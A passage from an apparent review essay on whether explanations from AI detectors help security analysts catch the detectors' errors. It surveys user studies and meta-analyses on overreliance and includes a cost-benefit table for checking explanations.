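### When only the explanation varies

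*Sage Advice?*, a study by Sandia researchers (Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues, 2021), separates the effect of explanations from the effect of verdicts. The 200 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, had to decide whether emails were spam. Each person judged 80 emails, half of them spam, and always saw a model's verdict. For some emails, they also saw the SHAP importance of three or seven features, such as links or spelling errors, as a graph or a table. The model was right 50% of the time for some participants and 88% for the rest.

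Explanations made no significant difference to participants' overall accuracy. But when the model missed spam, participants were more likely to agree with its wrong classification if they saw more features. This effect was clearest with the more accurate model. Participants also took longer with the seven-feature table than with no explanation. Those who had the more accurate model were better at catching its false alarms, even though these were rare.

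Stites and colleagues also created their errors artificially, by reversing the verdict without changing the features or their importance values. For a real missed spam email, the importance values would reflect how the model reached the wrong verdict, and people might react to them differently. With the 88% model, each participant saw only one missed spam email in each display format. The researchers also note that the participants weren't security analysts. Still, the study is better evidence than Microsoft's trial that the explanation itself can increase agreement with a wrong verdict.

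Both studies found the problem in cases where the software had called attacks or spam harmless. This may be because an explanation of a "malicious" verdict usually points to something specific that the analyst can check, such as a link to a fake website, while an explanation of a "harmless" verdict mostly shows that the software found nothing wrong. To overturn a "harmless" verdict, the analyst has to find the attack herself.

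### Two small studies with more favourable results

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) compared four styles of explanation in simulated triage. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background each handled 16 alerts, four in each style.

| Style | Correct decisions | Time per alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
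| Short written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| Counterfactual, with sliders to change the alert's details where possible | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence display with a rationale on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Participants read the written rationales quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Counterfactuals took the most effort, but one participant called them the clearest way to test whether the AI's logic matched their own. This seems plausible, since moving a slider shows how the verdict changes when an input changes, which a list of attributions can't show.

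The study can't show whether any of these styles helps people catch errors, because no group worked without explanations and Rajhans doesn't report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations. If the AI was right 82% of the time, someone who agreed with every recommendation would have scored as well as participants using the best style. Participants changed their initial judgement most often with the combined display, in 23% of cases, but some of those changes may have been from right to wrong.

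In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that selects which details of an alert to show. It uses SHAP to present evidence for and against each type of attack, but doesn't recommend a verdict. Of the 13 participants, 12 had never used an intrusion-detection system. Each participant classified four alerts with every feature visible and four similar ones with only the assistant's selection.

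Participants got 45 of 52 decisions right (87%), up from 34 (65%), and their average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. Encouragingly, seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from alerts chosen as difficult false positives, which every participant had got wrong when all the features were visible.

Participants reported using explanations about equally with and without the assistant's selection, so the experiment tested the effect of a shorter list of features, not the presence of explanations. When participants could switch between the short list and the full one, accuracy fell back to 65%. Singh and colleagues always ran this condition last, so tiredness may partly explain the drop, but some participants also struggled when the two lists gave different evidence.

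There is even less evidence from working SOCs. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies examine how such displays affect analysts' decisions. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), an AI assistant drafted verdicts on tickets that analysts then closed. Analysts closed seven tickets as benign after the assistant had drafted a verdict of "malicious". The assistant was clearly wrong about one of them. The alert concerned a harmless website that shows visitors their own IP address, and it included a link to a malware sample as background reading. The assistant looked up the sample even though nothing connected it to the machine. The analyst caught this mistake, but a list of disagreements can't show how many mistakes the assistant and the analyst both made.

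### Hundreds of experiments outside security

Because there are so few security studies, the wider research on people and AI matters more here. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 user studies of explanations and found mixed effects on both trust and how well people and AI perform together.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. Who was better at the task mattered more. In one experiment they cite, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they managed 69%. When the same researchers used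 bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI are also better at judging when to rely on it.

A newer analysis by the same group is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by more when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). However, this finding compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and say it doesn't establish a cause. Neither analysis separates how often people caught the AI's errors from how often they rejected its correct answers, so an explanation that made people agree more with a mostly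 correct AI would look beneficial in both.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made participants' decisions more accurate because participants followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. They didn't get better at telling good advice from bad.

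Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. People followed the AI's advice more when the two assessments agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had designed the study so that the AI was right equally often when the assessments disagreed. Disagreement didn't make people more careful. A dashboard that shows two explanation methods identifying the same feature could persuade analysts in the same way.

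Longer explanations may add to the problem. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in AI answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. It also cites work in which explanations did help, when they made it easy to see how the model's reasoning differed from the person's.

*How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (2020) also found a benefit. It compared three visual explanations, each built from relevant training examples, with no explanation, and people trusted a classifier appropriately when given an explanation. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, changes to the AI or its display improved people's reliance on the AI in seven studies, worsened it in five, and had no clear effect in six. Because the results are mixed, it would be useful to know what the successful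 explanations have in common.

### When checking an explanation is worth the time

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) propose that people tend to weigh effort against benefit when choosing whether to accept an AI's verdict, check its explanation, or do the task themselves. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if checking it takes little enough effort to be worthwhile.

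Suppose an assistant recommends closing alerts as harmless and is wrong one time in 20. Each error that nobody catches adds 300 minutes of work for the team later. Accepting the recommendations without checking them then adds an average of 300 / 20 = 15 minutes of work per alert. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| What the analyst does | Minutes spent now | Errors caught | Average later cost | Total |
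| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the verdict | 0 | None | 15 | 15 |
| Investigates from scratch | 20 | All | 0 | 20 |
| Checks a clear, revealing explanation | 2 | 80% | 3 | 5 |
| Checks a revealing but complicated explanation | 15 | 80% | 3 | 18 |
| Checks a clear explanation that rarely reveals errors | 2 | 10% | 13.5 | 15.5 |

Of the three explanations, only the clear, revealing one is worth reading instead of just accepting the detector's verdict. Reading the other two takes more time than it saves, so it is reasonable for an analyst to ignore them.

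This result can change when uncaught errors waste more time. If each one wastes 30,000 minutes instead of 300, accepting the verdict loses an average of 1,500 minutes per alert. Checking the best explanation reduces that average only to 302 minutes, because the check still misses a fifth of the errors, while a full investigation takes 20. Explanations therefore help most when errors waste enough time to justify a quick check but not a full investigation of every alert. An analyst under pressure may also count only the minutes she spends now, since somebody else loses the time later.

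Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in several experiments. When the task was harder to do alone, people used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overreliance rose. Overreliance fell when the researchers paid a larger bonus for correct work. People were also willing to give up some money for an AI with clearer explanations. The researchers conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, not just a fixed weakness in how people think.

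This may explain some of Microsoft's result. Bono's scoring rule gave four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. Without opening the files, an analyst who believed that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were right could expect 0.95 points for accepting one and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 for overturning it. Opening the files could raise that score but took time, and faster analysts earned more. Reading the rationale was no substitute, because Bono had written the planted rationales so that they wouldn't reveal the error. Under those conditions, accepting most of the verdicts was reasonable.

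Links to sources can help people judge an AI's suggestions better than explanations do, perhaps because sources give them something outside the AI to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while links to sources encouraged them to rely on correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones.

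For the 400 MB upload, an analyst can confirm an attribution of +15 to volume in seconds, but the attribution would be the same for a backup and for theft. A link to the nightly backup schedule takes perhaps a minute to check and could settle which it was. Like the table's last row, most feature attributions are quick to check but unlikely to show that the verdict is wrong.

### Whether experts are less easily misled

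Most of this evidence comes from people without relevant expertise. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used novices. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that this lack of expertise matters. They found automation bias in nine studies but not in four. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias gave experts a task from their own field. A few studies of experts on familiar tasks did find the bias, but the evidence was much weaker.

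Under the cost-benefit account, experts should be more likely to check a claim because they can do so faster and usually care more about the outcome. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), analysts who look for crimes committed by the same offender often cross-checked the AI's suggestions against their usual methods. This tests the AI's conclusion against separate evidence, which can expose an error even if the explanation doesn't.

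But Microsoft's participants were professional analysts doing a realistic security task, and they still missed far more of the mislabelled attacks. Perhaps they behaved more like crowd workers than they would at their own companies, since they were protecting somebody else's inboxes and earned more for working fast, though a busy SOC also rewards speed. Ziadeh and Knoche compare only a few studies, which differ in difficulty and many other ways besides expertise. Their comparison is a good reason not to apply Mechanical Turk results directly to analysts, but it doesn't justify assuming that analysts are immune.

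Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people rely more on an AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. A SOC could ask analysts to record a quick judgement before the explanation appears. Mishra and colleagues note that such methods, known as cognitive forcing, reduce overreliance but take more effort. Singh and colleagues warn that they can also lead people, particularly experienced analysts, to reject good advice. A team with a thousand alerts a day could probably do this only for a sample or for alerts it is about to close permanently.

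### When the detector changes between alerts

None of these studies tested a detector that updates while analysts use it. The closest evidence is the game by Bansal and colleagues, in which an update that introduced new errors made teams perform worse. However, its players were crowd workers who received no explanations.

Updates could make explanations more misleading. After 16 days of 400 MB uploads from account 4417, an assistant that consulted the upload detector could recommend closing a query about the account because "400 MB is within the account's normal range, and its mean is 344 MB". Both statements would accurately describe what the detector had learned, even if a thief had made the uploads. An analyst could discover the problem only by asking what the mean had been two weeks earlier.

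How often analysts see alarming scores may also affect how much they trust the detector. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* found that, in simulated triage, the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts could push people towards overreliance or lasting scepticism. An adaptive detector changes that frequency by itself as it learns. The backup job's score falls from 15 to about 3 before the alerts stop, so an analyst might take the later alerts less seriously even if she never investigated the first one.

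In a direct test, researchers would give some analysts a frozen detector and others an adaptive one, each with and without explanations, and plant errors before and after an update. They would then compare the share of errors each group caught. If each analyst saw one planted error, detecting a difference as large as the one in Microsoft's trial (17% versus 46%) would take about 40 analysts per group, and detecting a fall in missed errors from 40% to 30% would take about 350. Planting several errors per analyst would reduce the number of analysts needed, but planting too many would teach them to expect errors.
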